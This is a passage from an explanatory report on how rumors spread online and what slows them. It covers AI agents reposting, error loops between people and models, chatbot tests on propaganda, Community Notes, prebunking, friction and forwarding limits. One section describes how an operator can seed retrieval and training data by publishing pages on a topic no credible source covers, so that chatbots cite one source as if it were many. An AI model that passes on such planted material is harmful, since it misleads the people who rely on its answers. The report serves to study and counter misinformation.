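Agents would still help a rumor spread if people gave their posts somewhat less weight than posts from other people. The parent in the example shares after three sources and has seen the rumor from one neighbor and two agents. If the parent counts each agent as half a person, the total is two, and the parent doesn't share. The parent would then share after one more person posts the rumor, whereas without the agents it would take two more.

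People also have to notice that a contact is artificial. Participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment often misjudged whether a video was AI-made, and a one-line repost offers fewer clues than a video. An agent acting on someone's behalf may repost under that person's name, so contacts will see an endorsement from a friend. The discount is probably smallest in this case, which is also the case most like the choice experiments.

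Agents discount a source they know is unreliable, as the jump from three endorsements to more than nine shows. But an agent that receives only a count of endorsements cannot tell which ones to discount.

### A loop between people and models

The slower loop that Bos and Bosi describe, in which AI systems learn from people and people from AI systems, has two quantities. One is the average error in people's beliefs, *e*, where error means the distance between what someone believes and the truth. The other is the error in what the AI produces, *q*. Each round, they change as follows:

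e(next) = m × e + b × q

q(next) = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

The number *m* is the strength with which people pass errors to each other, and *b* is the strength with which the AI passes errors to people:

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α

b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is how much people amplify errors, for instance by resharing them. People remove a share δ of errors by checking or forgetting, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. In the second equation, γ is the weight of older training data in a new model, so 1 − γ is the weight of what people currently believe.

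Bos and Bosi separate two forces, which they call AI contagion and the AI multiplier. AI contagion can be seen alone by holding the AI's error constant, as if developers never retrained it. People's error then grows without limit if m is 1 or more, even from a small steady supply of AI errors, and levels off at b × q ÷ (1 − m) if m is below 1. The second equation adds the AI multiplier, in which people's errors enter the next model and come back to them.

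With both forces at work, errors die out if

m + b < 1

and grow if the sum is above 1. The reason is easiest to see when people and the AI start with the same error. After one round, people's error is m + b times what it was. If that is smaller, people's beliefs have improved, and the next AI model learns from better material. The weight γ does not appear in the condition, because it affects only how fast errors grow or shrink.

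Suppose people amplify errors by 5 percent each time they pass them around, so that α is 1.05. The table compares four situations.

| Situation | m | b | m + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI; people remove 10% of errors | 0.945 | 0 | 0.945 |
| AI supplies 30% of information; people still remove 10% | 0.662 | 0.270 | 0.932 |
| AI supplies 30%; people remove only 2% | 0.720 | 0.294 | 1.014 |
| The same, with a filter removing 10% of the AI's errors | 0.720 | 0.265 | 0.985 |

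Adding AI makes the system slightly more stable as long as people check as much as before. This follows from the equations, not from the numbers chosen. Without a filter, m + b is a weighted average of (1 − δ)α, the value for a society without AI, and 1 − δ, which is always below 1. AI therefore cannot make a society unstable if it would be stable without AI. In a society that is already unstable, unfiltered AI slows the growth of errors because it repeats them without amplifying them as people do.

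Bos and Bosi conclude that greater use of AI calls for stronger filtering, even in societies that would be stable without AI. But for those societies, their formula for the necessary filtering always gives a negative number, which means no filter is needed. Their conclusion holds only if something else also changes as AI use grows.

In an extension of the model, people choose how much effort to put into checking. They put in less as AI becomes more common or less accurate, because checking becomes harder or less rewarding. In the third row of the table, the share of errors they remove has dropped from 10 to 2 percent, and errors now grow. A filter that removed about 5 percent of the AI's errors would stop this growth.

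However, the growth is slow. If each new model gives equal weight to old data and current beliefs, errors in the third row take about 77 rounds of retraining to double. The model also includes only the size of errors, so two people who are wrong in opposite directions never correct each other, though in life they sometimes do. Both points suggest that the loop is less dangerous with a single rumor than with a mistaken belief that people hold for years.

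The shape of the network matters less in this model than in complex contagion. When people listen mainly to others like themselves, errors last longer within each group, but the condition for long-run growth stays the same. People average what they hear, so a single source always has some effect, whereas complex contagion requires several.

### Checking matters more than recycling

In *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with a very different model. They track competing answers to a question about a new topic, such as why the tap water smells odd this morning. Copies of each answer spread among web pages, a search engine, a set of curated training data and a language model that also uses the search engine. When people reuse an answer from the search engine or the language model, they post it on the web, where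 both systems can find it again.

Two of the answers are good, with qualities of 0.5 and 0.4, and one is bad, with a quality of 0.1. Each time someone is about to copy an answer, the chance that the copy goes through is proportional to the answer's quality plus a carelessness term, C. The bad answer is a third as likely to get through as the best one when C is 0.1, and 73 percent as likely when C is 1. Over three rounds of copying, those figures fall to about 4 percent and 39 percent.

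The researchers compared a web without AI, a web where people reuse ten search results for every AI answer, and a web where they reuse ten AI answers for every search result and no longer judge the AI answers carefully. Bad answers made up a smaller share of reused content in the second web than in the first. In the third, their share was about ten times as high as in the other two.

Recycling does not explain the difference, because in both cases with AI, between 60 and 70 percent of what the language model held about the topic had come from AI answers. Yet one case had fewer bad answers than the web without AI, and the other had far more. The third case changes several settings at once, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause. But if people judge AI answers and search results with equal care, switching between them should make little difference to quality. The most likely cause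 is that people judge AI answers less carefully, which is also the deciding factor in Bos and Bosi's extension.

Neither model measures how much care people take. Garetto and colleagues cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information, and users overlooked it 39 percent of the time. Current language models make far fewer such mistakes, but that may give people less reason to look for the ones that remain.

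Chance matters most at the start. In 30,000 simulated runs of a topic's first 120 days, with people relying heavily on AI, bad answers sometimes outnumbered good ones because they had appeared earlier. This happened less often if the system declined to answer while it had little information, but this left more questions unanswered. A chatbot that doesn't answer questions about tap water on the first morning of the rumor is less useful, but it cannot become another source for the rumor.

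### How often chatbots repeat false claims

Tests of real chatbots suggest that they reject most false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Half of the questions assumed the claim was true, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

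NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the claim uncritically, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the claim at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. A parent who asks a chatbot about the rumor may therefore be better off than one who reads the first page of a search. Google objected that such questions are rare, and the test doesn't show how often people receive false answers in ordinary use.

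Some answers were partly right but might not have helped readers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. A note that official confirmation was missing appeared only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Someone who shared only the first lines would have spread the claim with a respectable magazine as its source.

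*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine from the British think tank Demos, found less favorable results. As Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and asked five language models about them in English, French and German. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but the founder of the Russian mercenary company Wagner set it up, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The models endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6 percent of the answers, discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions in 30.9 percent, and rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52 percent.

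Some of the models tested were not the ones the public uses. OpenAI replied that the researchers had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished its raw model from its finished product. The study shows what can happen in software built on cheaper models, which many companies use, but it is weaker evidence of what ChatGPT users would have seen.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

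The rates differ partly because the studies tested different kinds of claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little, and found little evidence that Russia, by flooding the web, had deliberately trained chatbots to repeat its claims. The Demos claims were lurid stories that few reliable outlets would have discussed, such as one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. A chatbot that searches the web for such a story may find little except the pages where it originated. An operator can therefore create a data void by making up a story that nobody else has written about.

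### Where a deliberate source can start the loop

The Foundation's pages seem to have been prepared for use by AI systems. In Miller (2026), *AI Manipulation*, a Demos researcher explains that 98 percent of the pages they audited gave AI systems unlimited permission to extract text. The models reached the operation's content through 437 links on a network of sites that reinforced one another. The report calls this "synthetic laundering" because it makes one source look like many.

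AI systems that pass claims on matter most when people share a claim only after seeing it in several sources. If a chatbot's answer about the water rumor cites three sites, a parent who needs three sources before sharing may count them as three, or as four with the chatbot, even if one person wrote all the pages. An operator can therefore put up three web pages and wait for someone to ask, instead of infiltrating the parents' groups with three convincing accounts. But the operator cannot choose who asks, and most people never ask a chatbot about a rumor they have just heard.

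A government can also shape what models say without targeting them. NPR describes research published in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. State control of the press appears to have influenced the models through their training text, even though that text was meant for citizens. In Bos and Bosi's terms, this is a steady supply of error that only checking or filtering removes.

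After the first step, the loop can continue without anyone intending to deceive. A user who quotes a chatbot in a parents' group may believe every word, and the company that later trains a model on the group's posts has no stake in the rumor. In the equations, a planted falsehood and a misread maintenance notice grow or fade under the same condition. They can differ in how long the void of reliable sources lasts. A water company can deny a rumor about its maintenance within hours, which gives chatbots something better to cite. Hospitals, newspapers and ministries are unlikely to publish a careful page about an absurd planted story until it has already spread.

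## Do corrections and warnings slow the spread?

When a water company denies the rumor, its denial becomes a second contagion that competes with the rumor for the same parents. *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking* (Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of competition. Everyone in the model either believes the hoax and spreads it, knows it is false and spreads the correction, or holds neither view. In this model, adopting a claim means both believing it and sharing it.

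At each step, a person with no view has a fixed chance, β, of taking one up, and their contacts determine which. Each contact who spreads the hoax has a weight of 1 + α, and each who spreads the correction has a weight of 1 − α, where α is the hoax's credibility. If α is 0.5, it takes three contacts spreading the correction to balance one spreading the hoax. At each step, believers also have a chance, p, of checking the claim and switching to the correction. Anyone with a view can also forget it, with probability f.

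The model's equations imply that the hoax dies out if

p > 2αf ÷ ((1 − α)(1 − f)).

The spreading rate β doesn't affect how much checking is needed to eliminate the hoax, because it speeds up the correction as much as the hoax. With the hoax's credibility α at 0.5 and 10 percent of people forgetting at each step, 22 percent of believers must check the claim at each step. If 30 percent forget, 86 percent must check, and if more than a third forget, no amount of checking is enough. Forgetting helps the hoax because people who forget the correction can fall for the hoax again, and the hoax is the more credible message.

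Tambuscio and colleagues also split people into a gullible group and a skeptical one. When people forgot slowly, links between the groups carried the correction to the gullible, so separating the groups helped the hoax spread. When people forgot quickly, the same links carried the hoax to the skeptics, and separating the groups made no overall difference.

The model's assumptions favor fact-checking. The correction spreads at the same underlying rate as the hoax, and believers start checking at once, whereas real corrections usually arrive later.

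### Why a late correction changes little

Suppose 100 accounts post the water rumor and its reproduction number is 0.9, so it would get about 1,000 shares in total. A correction on every copy then cuts each reader's chance of sharing by a third, which lowers the reproduction number to 0.6.

| When the correction appears | Shares already made | Final total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the 100 original posts | 100 | 250 | 75% |
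| After 5 rounds of resharing | 469 | 557 | 44% |
| After 10 rounds | 686 | 738 | 26% |
| After 15 rounds | 815 | 846 | 15% |

The correction is equally persuasive in every row and always prevents 83 percent of the shares still to come. That is far more than a third because each share it prevents would have led to others. But by the fifteenth round, few shares are left to prevent.

Professional fact-checks are often published after most of a cascade is over. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites research on the 2022 US midterms that found the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared.

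### Community Notes on X

Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, are faster, and researchers have studied their effects more closely than those of any other correction system. In X's early internal tests, people who saw a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost a misleading post. These tests compare individuals, so they don't count the people who never see a post because someone else decided not to repost it.

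Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect of notes on whole posts. They tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023, and X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared, chosen to nearly match its history of views, likes, replies and reposts before its note appeared. After the note appeared, posts gained 46 percent fewer reposts and 13.5 percent fewer views than their comparisons, or about 38 percent fewer reposts per view, so notes seem to work mainly by making posts less appealing.

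Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6 percent, because the average post had already collected about three-quarters of its reposts.

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 39% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

Posts that got quick notes may have differed in other ways, such as being easier to refute, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. Views of posts in the slowest group grew 14 percent more than views of the comparison posts, which suggests that a very late note can draw attention to a post people had stopped looking at.

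Notes also changed the shape of the cascades. Among posts that grew by the same amount, those with notes had shorter chains of reposts. This is consistent with notes having more effect on people who see a post through a chain than on the author's own followers, who may share the author's views or feel some loyalty. Notes may therefore work best on the person-to-person spread that contagion models describe.

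Other research appears to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research group found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent in one study, but found no effect on engagement in another. The latter, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), looked at engagement across the platform after X expanded the feature and suggested that notes came too late to affect the most viral stage.

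Both results can be right, because most misleading posts never get a note. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never display one. If notes appeared on 9 percent of misleading posts and cut their total reposts by 11.6 percent, reposts of misleading posts overall would fall by about 1 percent. The real figure could be higher if notes appear more often on popular posts, or lower because many misleading posts have no proposed note. Either way, the effect would be hard to detect in a study of the whole platform.

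Coverage by community notes was still low in late 2026. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes a NewsGuard study in which 93.1 percent of false claims about the US midterms had no note. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes covered 3 percent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

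Notes also do little to change what the users they correct post next. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable difference in how much misleading content was later posted by users whose posts had received visible notes and users whose posts had notes proposed but never shown. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that notes did not cause users to lose followers. A note can therefore shrink one cascade, but a prolific sharer can still start another with the same audience.

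### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature for X's owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86 percent in the following year. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52 percent of displayed notes. AI writing mostly added to people's work. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no human-written proposal and 30 percent had no AI-written one.

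In an independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, center and right all found the AI notes more helpful on average. Yet X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-made content, where there may be no authoritative page to cite.

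Writing notes faster helps only if people also rate them faster. Some posts now reach X's AI writer within nine minutes, but a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X displays it. Laprevotte found that about a third of the notes that passed every other test lacked only more ratings of the same quality, and many of the older ones had stopped receiving ratings after a day. Laprevotte's alternative rule displays a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already displayed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule displayed about 36,000 additional notes, but notes displayed under both systems appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

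Relying on AI writers also concentrates the work. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. If they all miss the same kinds of falsehoods, more notes from them won't correct those falsehoods. Human-written notes on posts the AI writers skipped are a partial safeguard.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it, usually by showing them a weakened version with the facts that refute it. Under simple contagion, it lowers the chance that an exposure leads to a share. If a warning halves that chance and the water rumor has a reproduction number of 1.1, the rumor stops sustaining itself once just over 18 percent of people, spread evenly through the network, have received the warning.

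Under complex contagion, a warning may raise the threshold instead. As before, a parent whose ten contacts each have a 20 percent chance of posting the rumor has a 32 percent chance of sharing it at a threshold of three. If the warning makes the parent wait for a fourth source, the chance falls to 12 percent. The drop is large because few parents hear the rumor from many contacts.

The effect of real warnings is less clear. Scientific American's *Misinformation Really Does Spread like a Virus, Epidemiology Shows* includes a disease model in which debunking barely slows a falsehood but prebunking at scale contains it. However, the model assumes that debunking is 5 percent effective and prebunking about twice that. If 10 percent effective means that the chance of sharing falls by a tenth, warning everyone would stop only rumors with a reproduction number below about 1.11.

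*Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes a trial that measured how warnings affect belief in rumors. Researchers from Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology assigned 4,293 registered US voters to one of five rumors about the 2024 election. Some people first read a short AI-written article refuting the rumor, and others read one about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumor, adapted from the news site Breitbart. Confidence in the rumor rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those without the warning and fell slightly among those who had it. The effect was still present a week later, but smaller.

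The warning therefore canceled out the small effect of one persuasive article. The trial did not expose people to a rumor from several friends, and a change in belief doesn't necessarily produce an equal change in sharing. The warning's effect faded, which suggests repeating the warning shortly before people are likely to need it.

AI makes that easier. Once experts had refined the instructions, articles straight from the language model worked as well as ones that people had reviewed further. But somebody still has to foresee the rumor. Claims about voting machines return at every election, whereas few people would predict that a parent will misread a particular maintenance notice. The water company could still warn customers in the notice that people sometimes mistake such work for a safety problem.

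### Labels on AI-made content

Readers can learn from an AI label how a post was made, but not whether its claim is true. The label could reduce trust in the water company's own AI-made video as much as in a fake one. According to the review of AI-made health misinformation, disclosure also doesn't reliably reduce sharing.

Explaining what is wrong with an image seems to work better than a bare label. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that raised concerns about altered media were among those with the largest reductions in reposts. This is an association, and the notes contained more than a bare label. People also put more trust in notes that explain why a post is misleading than in flags showing only that a fact-checker has reviewed it.

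Labels can also make unlabeled videos more credible, including AI-made ones the platform missed. Suppose 20 of 100 videos about the tap water are AI-made and a platform labels 10 of those 20. Of the 90 unlabeled videos, 10 are AI-made, so a careful reader should lower their estimate of the chance that an unlabeled video is AI-made from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Readers who assume that the platform catches every AI-made video will take the 10 it missed for genuine.

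Researchers call the extra credibility of unmarked posts the implied truth effect. Even a small effect could cancel the benefit of a correction system with low coverage. If notes cut total reposts by 11.6 percent for the 9 percent of misleading posts that carry them, a rise of just over 1 percent in reposts of the other 91 percent would offset the reduction. Slaughter and colleagues could not test whether this happens on X.

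The problem will grow if AI-made content becomes harder to identify. Chrysidis and colleagues found that both specialized detectors and general AI models got worse at telling AI-made images from genuine ones as image generators improved. Human contributors take longer to add a first note to AI-made posts, but raters agree on that note more often, so people can make up for some of what automatic labels miss.

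### Getting the truth out early

Believers can change their minds in Tambuscio and colleagues' model, but nobody does in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, so a true message can persuade only people who have not yet taken a side. Adopting a message in this second model means believing it, and people stay silent about their view if their confidence is lower than their tendency to censor themselves. Their confidence grows when more of their contacts voice the same view than the opposite one.

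One study simulated a disaster in networks of 1,000 people, where the true message was a warning and the false one a reassurance. At the start, 5% of the people had the true message and 5% had the false one. The study then varied which people started with the true message.

| Who starts with the true message | Correctly informed in the end, sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| The most outspoken people | 51% | 53% |
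| People chosen at random | 43% | 38% |
| The people most prone to self-censorship | 31% | 24% |

They also tried adding outside experts who never stay silent. In sparse networks, experts making up 2 percent of the population, with four random contacts each, were enough to change the outcome. In dense networks, it took 5 percent to bring at least half the population to the truth, because four contacts are a smaller part of each conversation there.

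The model reproduced how messages spread among 1,240 people in online evacuation games, where players could send their neighbors a "safe" or "danger" signal, but the researchers did not test the seeding strategies on people. The results also depend on a bias toward good news, which they set at 1.3 to 1 after seeing how many players failed to evacuate. That bias works against the truth when the truth is a warning, as with a rumor that a flood alert is a hoax. It would help the correction in the case of the water rumor, where the falsehood is alarming and the company's denial is comforting.

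### When a correction needs several sources

Although the researchers describe their model as complex contagion, its equations allow a single source to convince someone of a falsehood. A person whose only outspoken contact spreads the falsehood has a 30 percent chance of believing it in each round, and ten such contacts would not raise that chance. The chance depends on the balance between contacts who spread the falsehood and contacts who spread the truth. If that person also has one contact who spreads the truth, the chance falls by nearly half, even though the model's bias favors the falsehood.

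Correcting a falsehood is harder if people need several sources before they accept either the falsehood or the correction. Suppose a parent's threshold is three, and three members of the parents' group have shared the water rumor. The company's denial counts as only one source, so a doctor and a school in the parent's feed might also have to share it. The reasoning for planting a falsehood within one group also applies to correcting it, so denials from three members of the parents' group would do more good than denials from thirty accounts elsewhere.

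A Community Note partly avoids this problem because it appears on the post itself and doesn't have to spread through the parent's contacts. It may also be more useful under complex contagion. In the earlier example, a parent with ten contacts had a 32 percent chance of seeing the rumor from at least three of them. If early notes led the parent to disregard 9 percent of those posts, the chance would fall by about a sixth, to 27 percent. An operator could weaken this effect by making a new image for each account, because X automatically copies a note only to posts with the same image or link.

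Corrections that convince no one at first may still matter. In the model in *Competing Social Contagions with Opinion Dependent Infectivity* (Sampson and Restrepo, 2025), every exposure moves a person's opinion a little, even if the person doesn't adopt the claim. Suppose opinion is measured from −1 to 1, and a rumor's reproduction number is 0.8 when opinion is neutral. Under one of the paper's example settings, that number rises to 1.02 if average opinion moves 0.3 toward the rumor and falls to 0.63 if it moves 0.3 away. A rumor that is dying out can therefore recover if repetition has made people more receptive.

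How long people keep correcting a claim may matter more than how many people correct it. Corsin, Zino and Ye (2024), in *An evidence-accumulating drift-diffusion model of competing information spread on networks*, simulated people who gradually accumulate evidence from their contacts and slowly forget it. How long committed sources kept sharing affected the outcome more than how many sources there were. This suggests that a water company would do better to keep answering questions for weeks than to issue a single denial through many accounts. But when committed sources on both sides were numerous and persistent enough, the population ended up divided between the two messages.

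## Do changes to platforms and networks slow the spread?

A platform can change how every post spreads, for example by adding a step before people share, capping the number of chats a message can go to or ranking posts differently. Unlike a Community Note, which acts on one post after somebody has noticed it, these measures don't require anyone to judge the water rumor first. They therefore work from the first share, but they also slow the water company's denial.

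### Friction before sharing

Friction is a small obstacle or prompt between wanting to share a post and sharing it, such as a question about whether the post is accurate. Suppose 100 accounts post the water rumor and its reproduction number is 1.2. The tenth round of resharing produces about 620 shares, and the rumor is still growing. If a prompt leads one in five people who would have shared it to give up, the reproduction number falls to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The tenth round then produces about 66 shares, and the cascade dies out after about 2,500 in total. The same prompt could not stop a rumor with a reproduction number above 1.25. It would lower a reproduction number of 2 only to 1.6.

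A prompt on every post can still reduce the spread of falsehoods more than that of true claims. If a false claim has a reproduction number of 0.85 and a true one 0.5, a 20 percent cut lowers the total shares per original post from 6.7 to 3.1 for the false claim and from 2 to 1.7 for the true one. The false claim loses more because more of its shares depend on earlier ones. A true claim that spreads just as readily, such as an urgent notice to boil water, would lose just as much.

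Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, added friction, a prompt that stops some reshares, to an early version of SimSoM, the simulated platform with inauthentic accounts. In their version, a post's quality is unrelated to its appeal, so falsehoods have no advantage for friction to remove. Friction alone reduced the number of posts without raising their average quality. Quality improved only when some users learned from the prompt and then chose what to reshare by quality instead of appeal. When the prompt stopped 10 percent of reshares and users always applied the lesson, average quality rose by more than a third. More frequent prompts did no better, because they also stopped users who had learned to choose well.

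Experiments suggest that prompts change some people's minds about sharing. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), participants who had chosen to share disinformation saw a prompt and chose again. About 66 percent still shared it after a prompt meant to distract them, 70 percent after one that asked them to take another perspective, and 78 percent after an existing type of prompt. Cuts of that size would bring a reproduction number of 1.2 down to between 0.80 and 0.93. The true effect is probably smaller, because the analysis covered only people who had already decided to share. Their answers could change in only one direction, and some might have changed their minds without a prompt.

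Platforms have had mixed results with adding friction to sharing. Jahn and colleagues describe the limited success of a Twitter trial that asked people to add a comment before sharing a post. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that accuracy prompts work less well when an operator floods people's feeds.

### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company cannot read them to look for falsehoods and limits forwarding instead. A user can forward a message to at most five groups, or to only one if people have already forwarded it many times (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025, *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*).

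The effect of a cap depends on how many people want to forward the message. Suppose every group has 100 members, no groups overlap, and everyone who forwards the water rumor sends it to as many groups as the cap allows.

| Cap on groups | Reproduction number if 1 in 1,000 members forwards | If 1 in 100 forwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A cap of five stops the less contagious rumor, while the more contagious one still grows fivefold each round.

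Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, found a similar pattern when they simulated spread through real networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Cutting the forwarding limit from 256 to five delayed spread by up to two orders of magnitude, but highly viral messages still reached the whole network. That outcome is likely in the basic model because people in it never lose interest. When the researchers gave messages a limited life, a message that circulated for 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users. A delay could matter more in practice, since 80 percent of the images they tracked lasted no more than two days. It would also give a correction time to appear before most of the sharing has happened.

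WhatsApp reported that total forwards fell by 25 percent worldwide after it introduced its earlier limits on forwarding. That figure covers messages of every kind, so it does not show how much the limits slowed falsehoods.

Users can also get around the limits. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had marked in some places as "forwarded many times", 59 percent lacked the mark. For instance, someone who uploads a video again may be able to send it as if it had never been forwarded.

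Liu and colleagues collected more than 5 million messages from about 6,000 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh between October 2023 and June 2024, when both limits were in force. They estimated that misinformation still spread through more groups and along longer chains than other viral messages. The difference was small, as each group passed misinformation to about 3.7 others and ordinary viral messages to about 3.5. They had no comparable data from before the limits, so they could not tell how much further the misinformation would otherwise have spread.

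The one-chat rule mostly restricts harmless messages. A fact-checker classified 1,777 viral messages in their data and found that 65 percent were ordinary content such as greetings, advertisements, religious messages and local news, while only 23 percent were misinformation. The rule applies equally to propagandists and to neighborhood groups that use WhatsApp to organize help after a flood.

### Shorter chains or fewer contacts

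Limits on forwarding can also make messages more accurate. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) models messages that change as people relay them, as in the game of telephone. In the model, depth is how many times people have relayed a message, and breadth is how many people each person can receive it from.

Suppose the tap water is safe, and each time someone relays a message about it, "safe" has a 10 percent chance of becoming "unsafe" and "unsafe" has a 3 percent chance of becoming "safe". The first chance is higher because people tend to exaggerate danger.

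| Times relayed | Chance that the message still says "safe" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 8 | 48% |
| 20 | 28% |

After eight relays, a surviving message is more likely to be false than true. The general formula for the longest useful chain is

T* = [ln(½) + ln(1 − r)] ÷ ln(1 − m₁ − m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two chances of change and r is the smaller divided by the larger. Here r is 0.3 and T* is 7.5, so a platform should allow at most seven relays. In simulations with these rates, a cap of four or five gave the best chance that most of the messages a person received were true. If the two kinds of change are equally likely, true messages always keep a slight majority and no cap is needed.

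Some platforms cannot track how often people have relayed a message, but they can limit how many people each user sends it to. Suppose people pass on only a fifth of the messages they receive. If each person can hear from ten others, the number of messages that arrive doubles with every extra step from the source, so most come from far away and have had many chances to change. If each person can hear from only four others, the number falls by a fifth with every step, so nearby sources count for more. True messages outnumber false ones on average as long as breadth stays below

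d* = (1 − 2m) ÷ [p(1 − m₁ − m₂)],

where m is the larger chance of change and p is the chance that a person passes a message on. In the example, d* is 4.6. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a platform able to cap depth has no reason to cap breadth as well.

This argument fits a misunderstanding that grows as people repeat it, but it is much weaker for a planted rumor, which is false from the first post. Truong and colleagues point out that such models treat distortion as random, while an operator can deliberately flood people's feeds. A cap would still reduce how far the operator's posts travel, without making them more accurate.

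### Removing false signs of agreement

If people share a claim only after several sources repeat it, a modest cut in sharing has a larger effect. For example, a parent with ten contacts might share a rumor only after at least three of them have posted it. If friction lowers each contact's chance of posting from 20 to 16 percent, the chance that at least three post it falls from 32 to 21 percent. A platform can also prevent one operator from posing as three separate sources.

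The most direct way to slow the spread is to remove fake accounts or stop people from creating them. In the earlier example, with 500 inauthentic accounts and a 1 percent chance that a user follows any given one, 88 percent of users followed at least three. Removing half of those accounts at random would lower the figure to 46 percent, and removing nine in ten would lower it to about 1 percent. Truong and colleagues did not simulate takedowns or identity checks, but they found that infiltration is the most harmful tactic and noted that adding inauthentic accounts affects quality in their model just as greater infiltration does. These results indirectly support both measures.

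They also propose that accounts posting at very high rates should have to prove that a person runs them. This would help against flooding but do little against 500 accounts that each post the rumor once. Checking every account's identity would be more effective but cost much more. It would also create a problem for people who may need an account that nobody can trace, such as a nurse reporting unsafe conditions, a dissident or someone leaving an abusive partner. A check that confirms only that an account belongs to a unique person would protect them better than one that records a name, provided nobody can link the check to the account.

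Verification also leaves much of the problem unsolved. Most of the supersharers in the 2020 study seemed to be real people posting by hand, so they would pass, as would someone who lets an AI agent post under their own name. Verification can show that three accounts belong to three people, but not that those people reached the same conclusion independently.

Another proposal is to hide or correct the counts of likes and shares under a post. Jahn and colleagues argue that readers probably treat a high count as a sign of trust, which rewards operators who coordinate fake likes. But *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which headlines appeared with low, medium, high or no engagement figures. Across about 21,000 ratings, the figures had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought a headline was or how willing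 they were to share it. Hiding counts would therefore probably do little to change readers' judgments directly. Fake likes could still push a post higher in people's feeds, and hiding the number would not prevent that.

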